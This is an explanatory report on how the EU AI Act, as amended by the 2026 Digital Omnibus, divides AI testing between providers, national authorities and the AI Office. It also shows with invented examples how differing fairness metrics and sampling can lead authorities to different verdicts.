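# Non-binding coordination of AI safety evaluation among EU Member States

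## Who tests AI in the EU, and what is left to voluntary coordination?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It prohibits a few practices and sets detailed safety requirements for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. The Act places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the base for other products.

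The Act sets the same requirements in all 27 Member States but rarely specifies the test that shows whether a system meets them. Under Article 9(8), a provider (the company that puts a system on the market under its own name) must test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider chooses both the metrics and the thresholds. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum figure and lists no accepted measures.

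Example:

Two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One measures how often the ranking agrees with the decisions of experienced recruiters. The other measures how often the software wrongly ranks qualified applicants at the bottom, and compares the rate for men and women. Both report good accuracy. An official checking both products could use a third measure and reach a different view of either, without anyone having misread the law.

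An AI evaluation is any structured test or assessment of what an AI model or system does, how well and how safely. The EU relies mainly on technical standards, guidelines, codes of practice and regular meetings of officials to make evaluations more consistent across countries. Very little of this obliges a national authority to test in a particular way.

The EU revised the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, unofficially merges the two laws into one text, with the old wording still visible.

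### Before sale: conformity assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, a conformity assessment must demonstrate that it meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, including those on data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. For most high-risk systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, Article 43(2) prescribes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own system and paperwork without an outside body. The seven are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission can bring in outside assessors by delegated act, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough assessors are available.

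The eighth area is biometrics, such as remote face recognition. Here the procedure depends on harmonised standards, the European technical standards that experts write at the Commission's request and that companies use voluntarily. A provider that has applied them in full may assess its own system. A provider that has applied only part of them, or that has none to apply, must go to a notified body, an organisation that a Member State has designated to carry out third-party assessments. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which also allow providers to assess their own systems. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

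AI inside a product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, goes through that law's assessment procedure, with the AI requirements added. Some of these laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards, but it must then also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. If neither is available, the manufacturer must use an outside assessor, so delays in the standards affect who does the testing as well as how it is done.

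A provider may choose any notified body in the EU. If one body tested less strictly than the others, applicants would have a reason to go there. The Act contains two safeguards, and they differ in strength:

- Under Article 37 the Commission investigates doubts about a notified body's competence. It can suspend or withdraw the designation if the Member State fails to act.
- Under Article 38 the notified bodies meet in a coordination group. Each Member State's notifying authority, which designates and monitors the bodies, must ensure that they take part. Nothing in the article makes the group's conclusions binding on them.

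### After sale: market surveillance

Once a system is on the market, a market surveillance authority, the national body that can restrict or withdraw products, is usually responsible for checking it. Under Article 79, the authority must evaluate a system when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The evaluation covers all the requirements and obligations of the Act. If the system fails, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. The authority can also require measures for a system that passes the evaluation but that it finds dangerous (Article 82).

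For this purpose, providers must give the authority access to their documentation and their training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can also ask the authority to organise a technical test when the documentation is not enough to determine whether an infringement occurred.

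None of these provisions prescribes a testing method, and a country may have more than one authority that tests AI. Under Article 74, the financial supervisor normally checks the AI that banks use in their financial services, and the authority for medical devices normally checks AI in those devices. For police, border and justice uses, the Member State must name its data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. Two authorities in the same country could therefore test in different ways.

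Authorities may use different methods for these checks, but a test used in only one country could still lead to a product's removal from all 27 national markets. When a company does not fix the problem and an authority restricts its system, the authority must notify the Commission and the other Member States. If nobody objects within three months, the measure is considered justified, and the other authorities must ensure that the system is also restricted in their own markets. If an authority objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission decides within six months of the notification, and its decision binds the Member States.

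This should give authorities a practical interest in methods their neighbours will accept. That is still an expectation, because no authority can enforce the high-risk requirements before December 2027.

### General-purpose models: the AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and, since August 2026, a wider group of AI systems. (In law the two are the same, because Article 3(47) treats every reference to one as a reference to the other.) National authorities do not supervise general-purpose models, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers.

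Developers test their own models first. If a model falls into the "systemic risk" category, which is for the most capable models, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The article does not specify which protocols to use. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they have met this duty, or show that they have met it in another adequate way.

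The AI Office can then run its own evaluation under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, the advisory body of Member State representatives. It can do so if the documents the developer handed over are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic risk investigation may follow an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Commission selects. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code.

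Detailed rules for these evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules govern the procedure for access, the choice of experts, written observations and the protection of confidential information. They require the Commission to specify the technical means, components and conditions of the access that a developer must grant.

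Because the EU has a single public enforcer, there is little risk that 27 authorities will judge a model's compliance differently. The risk returns when another company builds a product on the model, since a national authority will usually have to evaluate that product. If the authority cannot finish its evaluation because it lacks information about the model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

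### Research evaluation: AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are public technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI, usually without enforcement powers. The United Kingdom set up the first in 2023. France followed in 2025 with INESIA, which links existing public laboratories and the national cybersecurity agency and is not a regulator. These institutes study what a model can do, such as whether it could help with a cyberattack, and often need the developer's consent to access the model before its release.

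The AI Act gives the institutes no role of their own, and a poor result in one of their tests does not by itself oblige a company to do anything. Their work can still reach the regulators. The Commission could appoint experts from an institute for an Article 92 evaluation, provided they are independent of the developers. An institute's methods could also be included in a standard or a benchmark.

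The Act provides for another kind of shared public testing capacity. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which test products for market surveillance authorities and give them technical advice. According to *Recital 152*, these structures are meant to support enforcement and strengthen the capacities of the Member States. Each authority decides whether to use them.

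### Soft law, and how binding each instrument is

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the legal acts that EU institutions can adopt. A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every Member State. A directive binds Member States to a result but lets them choose the form and methods. A decision binds those to whom it is addressed. Recommendations and opinions are not binding.

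Guidelines, codes of practice and technical standards do not appear in the list. Lawyers group them with recommendations and opinions as soft law, meaning rules of conduct that are not legally binding but are meant to have practical effects. Soft law can also have indirect legal effects. In *Grimaldi* (1989), the Court of Justice held that national courts must take a recommendation into consideration when they interpret national law that implements it, or when it supplements binding EU rules.

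It is more useful to place these measures on a scale from binding to voluntary than to sort them into two groups. The articles of the AI Act and the Commission's decisions under them are at the binding end. Harmonised standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal come next. Nobody has to use these standards, but if a product follows one, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

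Below that are guidelines under a "comply or explain" procedure, which the EU uses in financial supervision. A national supervisor given a guideline by the European Banking Authority has two months to confirm that it will comply or explain why it won't, and the Authority publishes any refusal. Ordinary guidelines are weaker still, because an authority can ignore them without saying so. Informal exchange, such as a working group in which officials compare cases, is the weakest form.

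The main instruments of the amended AI Act that bear on testing fall on the scale roughly as follows.

| Instrument | Article | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and accuracy requirements | 9, 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding |
| Commission decision on a disputed national measure | 81 | Member States | Binding |
| Common specifications | 41 | Providers | Presumption of conformity; a provider that departs from them must justify an equivalent solution |
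| Harmonised standards | 40 | Providers | Voluntary; presumption of conformity once cited |
| Codes of practice | 56 | Developers of general-purpose models | Voluntary; help to show compliance, without a presumption |
| Commission guidelines | 96 | Companies and authorities | Not binding; Member States take them into account when they set penalties |
| AI Board recommendations and opinions | 66 | Commission and Member States | Advisory |
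| Joint investigations | 74(11) | Market surveillance authorities and Commission | Optional |
| Advice from testing support structures | 84 | Market surveillance authorities, Board and Commission | Advisory, on request |
| Benchmarks and measurement methods | 15(2) | No fixed addressee | The Commission only "encourages" them |

As the addressee column shows, most of the stronger instruments are addressed to companies and affect the authorities only through what the companies do. A cited standard is the clearest example of how such an instrument can constrain national testers. The standard is voluntary for the provider, but once the provider has used it, an authority that wants to find a breach of the requirements it covers has to overcome the presumption of conformity. The authority may have to argue that the standard itself is deficient, which is one of the grounds that Article 79(6) requires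 authorities to indicate when they notify a measure.

Instruments that address the authorities directly are much weaker. The Act has no general comply-or-explain procedure for authorities, and its duties to explain fall mostly on others. A provider must justify a departure from common specifications, while a Member State owes a "detailed explanation" only if it considers that a common specification falls short of the Act's requirements. Under Article 70(8), national authorities that give advice are to take the guidance of the Board and the Commission into account "as appropriate". Article 80 is a little firmer. An authority that suspects a provider of wrongly classifying its system as not high-risk must evaluate the classification against the Act's conditions and the Commission's guidelines. This evaluation addresses whether the requirements apply, but Article 80 leaves open how to test for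 them.

The authorities meet in the AI Board, which can recommend a common test but cannot impose one. Each Member State has one representative, and the AI Office provides the secretariat and attends without a vote. The Board's tasks under Article 66 include contributing to "the harmonisation of administrative practices" and to the development of benchmarks. One of its standing sub-groups brings together the market surveillance authorities.

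In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) describes the result as a hybrid model in which national enforcement still dominates, and reports researchers' concern that enforcement could be uneven. Marcelin contrasts this with EU data protection law, under which national authorities must follow a set procedure to cooperate on cross-border cases. The note dates from March 2026, before the Omnibus moved part of the work to Brussels.

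### Which systems moved to the AI Office, and which stayed national

In the amended Article 75 the European Union makes the AI Office exclusively competent for two groups of AI systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system;
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

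The change applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The old wording, which Osborne Clarke's consolidation shows as deleted text, already let the AI Office monitor a system whose developer had also made the model. The Omnibus made that competence exclusive and extended it to company groups and the platforms.

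National authorities remain responsible for some systems in the first group, even if one company made every part of them. These are AI related to products under the safety laws in Annex I, AI for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. According to recital 31, responsibility should remain national particularly where a sector has its own specific supervision.

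National authorities also remain responsible for supervising all other AI systems. These include systems that a company builds on another company's model, unless the system belongs to one of the very large platforms, and systems not based on a general-purpose model. National authorities also continue to supervise organisations that only use an AI system, unless those organisations belong to the same group as the provider.

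Example:

If an AI company trains a general-purpose model and sells a CV-ranking tool built on it, the AI Office supervises the company. National authorities supervise a start-up that licenses the same model and sells a rival tool. An employer that buys either tool answers to its national authority for how it uses the tool.

The two tools do the same job under the same requirements, but their makers answer to different supervisors. Centralisation has removed the risk that 27 authorities will judge the first tool differently, but it has created a new risk that the AI Office and the other supervisors will use different methods. The Omnibus does not require them to use the same tests.

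It does impose firm duties to cooperate. National authorities must assist the AI Office, including with inspections on their territory. The Office can also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, which the authority's officials do under their own national law. Under a procedure close to "comply or explain", an authority that suspects an infringement by a company the Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request. Within four months, the Office must say that it intends to act or explain why not.

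The AI Office also becomes responsible for pre-sale conformity assessment of systems under its supervision that need a third-party check. These should mainly be biometric systems, since the other areas of Annex III rely on self-assessment. The Commission must have notified bodies do the testing on its behalf. Member States designate these bodies, so even the centralised part of the system depends on national choices of tester.

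The new Article 60a, by contrast, lets each Member State decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which cover areas such as vehicles and aviation and, since the Omnibus, machinery. A Member State that opts in writes a testing framework, alone or with others, and notifies the Commission before using it. The article sets minimum contents for these frameworks, including a compulsory test plan. The frameworks can otherwise differ between countries, and some countries may not have one.

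### The new dates and the reasons for them

The Omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems:

- for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026;
- for AI in products under the safety laws of Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

A high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the new requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under recital 39, a company that has lawfully sold a single unit before that date can go on selling the same type and model without extra certification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The first national evaluations may therefore cover only part of the AI in use, mostly new or significantly redesigned products.

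The legislators give their reasons in the recitals, the non-binding explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. In recital 2, they write that compliance became more burdensome than expected because of delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national governance and conformity assessment frameworks. Marcelin illustrates the national delay with the Commission's list of single points of contact, which had entries for eight of the 27 Member States in March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

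Recital 40 repeats both points and adds that common specifications and alternative guidance were late too. The legislators considered that applying the requirements on the original date would have raised costs without justification. They ask for guidance, standards, common specifications and codes of practice to be ready in time, partly to reduce "the risk of divergent interpretation and uneven application of the rules across Member States".

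With that sentence the legislators accept that identical legal requirements will not produce identical practice on their own, and they rely on mostly voluntary instruments to close the gap. Yet in the same law they withdrew some of the Commission's powers to make such instruments binding, reasoning in recital 41 that harmonised conditions should be set only where "strictly necessary". The European Union gives no measurements to support either position. The warning about uneven application is a forecast, and neither recital 2 nor recital 40 cites a case in which two countries tested the same AI system and reached different results.

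## How could one tell whether countries test AI in the same way?

To find such a case, someone would have to give the same AI system to two national authorities and compare their work. The authorities could agree at any of three levels:

- text: they adopt the same guideline, standard or checklist;
- procedure: their officials use the same measures, data and limits when they check a system;
- verdict: they pass and fail the same systems.

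Convergence means growing similarity over time, so a researcher has to measure similarity at least twice. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) defines convergence as a fall in the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values are spread. Holzinger and Knill track the average separately, because countries can become more alike by growing either stricter or laxer. Their analysis concerns public policy in general, not AI, and covers only the policies that governments adopt. They write that the adoption of a programme is "a poor predictor of its implementation".

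### Why agreement at one level may stop there

Two authorities can adopt the same text and still test differently if the text leaves the method open. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks for assessors. One check is to verify that fairness metrics "are applied across protected groups", but the check does not specify which metrics. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, point out that neither the AI Act nor the Omnibus specifies the metrics.

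Accuracy sounds more objective, but it has the same problem. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss a skin cancer app whose makers advertised 99.8% accuracy. If 2 in every 1,000 users have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate, and it never finds a cancer. They identify four choices behind any accuracy result, each of which involves a judgement about which errors matter:

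- The metric. Recall is the share of actual melanomas that the system finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. An authority worried about missed cancers would look at recall, and one worried about needless referrals would look at precision.
- The balance between metrics. The F-score merges precision and recall into one number. A parameter sets their relative weight, but its effect is not linear, so an outsider cannot easily tell what the developer gave priority to.
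- The measurement. A test set can contain the right share of women and the right share of each ethnic group, and still misrepresent the women of one ethnic group.
- The threshold. A system that replaces a dermatologist's check-up arguably has to outperform dermatologists. A weaker system may be good enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

Providers must list and justify their metrics in the technical documentation, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that existing technical standards do not prescribe a metric for a given use either. They analysed the choices but did not observe any authority making them. Their work therefore shows how procedures could differ and gives researchers four points to compare, but it does not show how much procedures differ in practice.

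Authorities that follow the same procedure can still reach different verdicts, partly by chance and partly because a test score does not settle the legal question. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains that, under EU law, a court may find discrimination even if a system does well on a fairness metric. A disadvantage for one group may also be lawful if the practice has a legitimate aim and is objectively justified and proportionate. Two authorities could therefore calculate the same gap between men and women but disagree about whether the company's practice is justified.

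Authorities can also agree at a later level without agreeing at the earlier ones. For example, two authorities that have adopted no common text may hire the same testing contractor. Authorities with very different methods would also agree on easy cases, such as a system that rejected every woman, which would fail almost any test, so a useful comparison needs to include borderline systems.

### One recruitment system, two verdicts

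Example (all figures are invented):

Suppose a company sells software that selects job applicants for interview. Two authorities test it on the same 500 men and 500 women. In each group, 200 are qualified for the job. Authority A compares the selection rates of all the men and all the women. Authority B compares the selection rates of only the qualified men and the qualified women.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Result | Limit | Verdict |
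|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority A: all applicants | 150 of 500 (30%) | 125 of 500 (25%) | Ratio 0.83 | At least 0.80 | Pass |
| Authority B: qualified applicants | 130 of 200 (65%) | 106 of 200 (53%) | Gap of 12 points | At most 10 points | Fail |

Both calculations are correct, and both measures are in common use. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines them as the disparate impact ratio and the equal opportunity difference. Authority A uses the first to check whether men and women are selected at similar rates, while Authority B uses the second to check whether qualified men and women have similar chances of being selected. Authority B also has to decide who counts as qualified. If it relies on recruiters' past decisions, any bias in those decisions will affect the test.

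The verdicts can also be reversed. Suppose 200 men and 150 women are qualified, and the software correctly selects exactly those 350 people. Authority B finds no gap, but Authority A finds a ratio of 0.75 and fails the system.

The two measures can conflict in this way whenever the share of qualified people differs between groups. A system that favours qualified applicants can then equalise both only if it selects unqualified people from one group more often than from the other. In this example, the software could do so by also selecting 50 unqualified women. Grazioso and colleagues describe a similar dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that the scores predicted reoffending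 equally well for both groups. Both statements can be true if the groups' reoffending rates differ, so Grazioso and colleagues call the choice of criterion unavoidably normative.

Authority A's limit of 0.80 comes from the United States, and Authority B's limit is invented. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule may not last even in the United States. In October 2026 the EEOC submitted for review a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

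### How much of a disagreement is chance

The 1,000 applicants are only a sample of the people whom the software will eventually rank, and another sample would give slightly different rates. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. For the gap between two selection rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, the usual approximation is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

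In the example, the selection rates differ by 5 points. With 500 people in each group, the interval runs from about −0.5 to 10.5 points, so the data are compatible with no difference. With 5,000 in each group, it narrows to about 3.25 to 6.75 points. Authority B's 12-point gap, from 200 people in each group, also has a wide interval, about 2.4 to 21.6 points, which includes the authority's limit of 10.

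Two authorities with identical procedures can therefore reach different verdicts by chance alone. Suppose both use the 0.80 limit, each draws its own sample of 500 men and 500 women, and the true selection rates are 30% for men and 25% for women. About 35% of such samples give a ratio below 0.80, so the authorities disagree about 45% of the time. With 5,000 people in each group, they would still disagree about 19% of the time, because the true ratio (0.83) is close to the limit.

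A common procedure therefore has to fix the sample size and state what officials should do when the interval includes the limit. The EEOC guidelines cover part of this. Under them, a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, while a smaller difference may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. Raghavan and Kim (2026) write in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that significance tests are more robust than the four-fifths rule but share some of its critical limitations as measures of fairness.

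### Measuring agreement over many systems

One disputed system is weak evidence of how two authorities compare in general. Suppose instead that both test the same 100 systems. Authority A passes 80, Authority B passes 70, and 62 systems pass both tests.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| A fails | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The authorities agree on 74 systems (62 + 12), which sounds high. But two authorities that pass most systems will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

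κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each authority kept its pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Both would then pass 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of the systems and both would fail 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, so pₑ is 0.62. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

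Kappa is low because the two authorities often disagreed about which systems should fail. Of the 38 systems that failed with at least one authority, only 12 failed with both. A company's borderline product could therefore pass or fail depending on which authority tested it.

Because Authority B is stricter, kappa could not exceed about 0.74 here even if every system that passed with B also passed with A. With only 100 systems, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.54, so a small rise from one year to the next would be weak evidence that agreement had improved. Publishing the full table alongside kappa is safer.

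Comparing national pass rates is no substitute for comparing results on the same systems. If two authorities tested the same 100 systems and each passed 80, their pass rates would be equal, and by the standard deviation test they would have converged completely. But they could disagree on 40 of the systems, with each authority failing 20 that the other passed.

### Borrowing a method from laboratories

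Someone would have to arrange such overlaps, because ordinary enforcement will probably produce few of them. A measure that one authority takes against a product can extend to the other countries without a new test in each.

Chemical laboratories do this routinely through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results. Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, describe the steps:

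1. The organiser prepares a material similar to what the laboratories normally analyse, and checks that it is uniform and stable enough for every laboratory to receive practically the same sample.
2. The organiser assigns a value to the quantity in question, such as the concentration of lead, and keeps it secret until the reporting deadline.
3. The laboratories analyse their samples and report their results.
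4. The organiser converts the results into scores, informs each laboratory and offers advice to those that did badly.

The usual score is z = (x − X) / σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and σ is the spread the organiser accepts. If the assigned value is 50, the accepted spread is 5 and a laboratory reports 62, its score is 2.4. Organisers commonly treat scores between −2 and 2 as satisfactory. The current European guide, *Selection, Use and Interpretation of Proficiency Testing (PT) Schemes by Laboratories* (Brookman and Mann, 2021), is meant for laboratories, their customers and the assessors who accredit laboratories.

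A known weakness of the method is that laboratories generally know which sample is the test, and they use good scores to impress customers and assessors. Thompson and colleagues write that this puts pressure on analysts to excel in the test instead of working as they normally do, and that organisers can rarely detect when this happens. Some schemes occasionally send a blind sample, disguised as one from an ordinary customer. AI authorities might also take more care over a comparison than over their daily cases, so good agreement in a test would not prove that their routine results agree.

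An AI version would need:

- An identical system. The organiser has to freeze one version of the software and its settings for the whole round. If the answers vary from run to run, each authority has to repeat the test often enough to keep this variation apart from real disagreement.
- Protected test data. *Requirements for Quality Assurance of AI Models* (2025), which concerns software for detecting lung cancer, proposes that manufacturers have their software run in a sealed package at the testing body, so that they never receive the test cases. It also cites advice from the US Food and Drug Administration to draw cases at random from a larger pool and limit how often each is used.
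- A reference answer. The organiser could build a system with a known fault, such as a 12-point gap between qualified men and women. Chemists sometimes use the participants' consensus as the assigned value, but a consensus among authorities would show only that they agree, since all of them could have missed the same fault.
- Results for each test case. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results at this level of detail. Two authorities could report the same accuracy and have counted different answers as errors. In a proficiency test, the organiser would have to keep these details from the manufacturers, who could otherwise train on them.
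- A score for verdicts. The chemists' protocol covers numerical results. An organiser could give a selection ratio a z-score, but would need kappa or a similar statistic for a pass or a fail.

The organiser could also run the test in three rounds to find out what causes disagreement. In the first, each authority would use its own method and data. In the second, all would use the same data, and in the third, the same data and the same method. If the verdicts matched once the data were the same, differences in data would be the main cause. Any disagreement left in the third round would come from how officials carried out the method or judged the results.

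Market surveillance authorities could hold practice rounds before December 2027, because a practice verdict needs no legal force. The testing support structures that the European Commission must designate under Article 84 of the AI Act could organise them. The most similar existing exercises are three joint tests by public AI institutes, listed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

### Whether guidance was the cause

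If several such rounds showed agreement rising, EU guidance would be only one possible explanation. Holzinger and Knill call the influence of such guidance international policy promotion, in which an institution recommends a model and countries that depart from it come under pressure to justify themselves. They also describe other routes to the same result, including binding law, competition between countries and copying. Countries may even arrive at similar practices by responding independently to the same problem.

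| Possible cause | How it could make AI testing more alike | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidance | Authorities take up the recommended method | Change follows publication and is largest on the topics covered |
| International standards | Authorities inside and outside the EU use the same technical document | Similar change in countries that EU guidance does not address |
| Shared suppliers | Authorities buy the same testing tool or hire the same contractor | Agreement is highest among customers of one supplier |
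| Company practice | Companies adjust their products to pass well-known tests | Verdicts agree more on new products but not on a fixed set of older ones |
| Copying | An authority takes over a neighbour's method | Change follows the neighbour's decision, not the EU's |

Companies can affect how similar the authorities' test results look. Raghavan and Kim observe that courts apply statistical tests to existing practices, while developers use the same tests in advance as a target for their models. If developers aim at a well-known test, more products will pass it everywhere, and the authorities will seem to agree more even though they have not changed how they test.

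*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes hiring software whose components come from several vendors, each of which may optimise for a different fairness metric. National authorities that examine different components and rely on the vendors' own figures could therefore end up measuring fairness differently.

To isolate the effect of guidance, a researcher needs to estimate what would have happened without it. This is difficult in the EU because the Commission normally publishes guidance for all Member States at once. Comparing topics is more promising than comparing authorities that follow the guidance with those that ignore it. Comparing authorities would mislead, since the followers may have used similar methods already.

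Example (all figures are invented):

Suppose the Commission publishes a test method for recruitment software but none for credit scoring. Ten authorities test both kinds of system before and after publication, each time using a random sample from the same sealed pool. Average agreement between pairs of authorities, measured by kappa, rises from 0.30 to 0.55 for recruitment and from 0.30 to 0.45 for credit scoring. Influences common to both topics would explain 0.15 of the rise for recruitment, and the published method would explain the remaining 0.10.

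The calculation assumes that agreement on the two topics would have risen equally without the guidance. The estimate would be too low if officials also applied the new recruitment method to credit scoring, and probably too high if an international standard on recruitment software appeared in the same year.

For stronger evidence, the Commission could offer a detailed method and training to a randomly chosen half of the authorities that volunteer, and to the other half after the next round of tests. Until then, officials in the two halves would have to avoid discussing the method, which would be difficult because they meet regularly in the AI Board's sub-groups. The researcher would also have to record which authorities used the method, because some might accept the training and carry on as before. If agreement rose just as much among the authorities still waiting, the method and training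 would probably not be the reason.

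## How do national testing arrangements differ today?

Any such comparison requires a working authority in each participating country. Article 70 of the AI Act required every Member State to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority by 2 August 2025. More than a year later, most Member States had still not designated both.

### How many Member States have met the deadline

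The latest count, from 9 November 2026, appears in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), an article in the Greek business press. Fifteen months after the deadline, 11 of the 27 Member States had finished designating an authority and 16 had not. Six of the 16 had no authority at all: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. The European Commission confirmed that the other ten had taken only a provisional decision that still needed formal approval.

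The deadline is binding, and the Commission can open an infringement procedure, which may bring a Member State before the Court of Justice. In a letter obtained by Politico, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to do so. During the Omnibus negotiations, Ireland had asked for further consideration of either a German suggestion to extend the deadline or a pause before any infringement proceedings (Council of the European Union, 2026).

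*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, as of 23 July 2025, 13 Member States had not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted a national implementing law. It gives three causes for the delay, none of which concerns how to test AI. The first is disagreement within administrations about who should get which powers, reportedly the main difficulty in France. The second is slow parliamentary procedure. Luxembourg's government introduced its bill in December 2024, and the bill was still a draft in June 2026. The third is political events, such as the early elections in Germany in 2025.

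### Why the counts differ

Published figures rise over time, but they do not form a single series, because each one counts something different.

| Date | Source | What it counts | Member States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2025 | ECO News | Countries on the Commission's official list | 7 |
| March 2026 | Marcelin | Single points of contact on the Commission's list | 8 |
| 17 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Countries that have designated both kinds of authority | 9 |
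| 9 November 2026 | Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος | Countries not reported as late | 11 |

The first figure comes from ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). The second, which Marcelin took from the Commission, covers only the single points of contact. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes this function as the central contact for the AI Office and the authorities of other Member States. A country can name its contact point before it has settled the rest. The list appears in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, which marks three of the eight entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) with an asterisk because the national decision was not yet final.

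Individual countries show how much the definition matters:

- Latvia's consumer protection authority was on the Commission's list without an asterisk. The Future of Life Institute rated Latvia only partly clear, since it treated the Latvian arrangements as proposals in a ministry report.
- Denmark, Finland and Malta were missing from the Commission's list, although the Institute counted all three as complete. Denmark's law had entered into force on the day of the deadline.
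- Slovakia had a draft law, which was enough for a "partial" rating in June. In November it was among the six countries without an authority.
- Hungary had designated both authorities by government decree, according to the Institute, yet it was also among the six in November. Neither source explains the contradiction, so Hungary's status remains unclear.

In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) attributes gaps in the Commission's lists to the time formal notification takes after a country adopts its law. He counts 72 bodies in 30 countries, including Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

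*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, gives a far higher figure because it includes the existing regulators for 38 categories of product, such as those covered by the laws in Annex I. On that basis, CMS concludes that the Member States did comply with the duty to give notice of their authorities. The tracker kept by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, avoids some of the confusion by separating official designations from pending ones and from cases where no authority is known.

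### One lead authority or many

The Act lets each Member State decide how to organise its authorities. Cyprus made its Commissioner of Communications the notifying authority, the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. Finland gave market surveillance to several existing bodies, including its energy, transport and medicines agencies, and has four notifying authorities.

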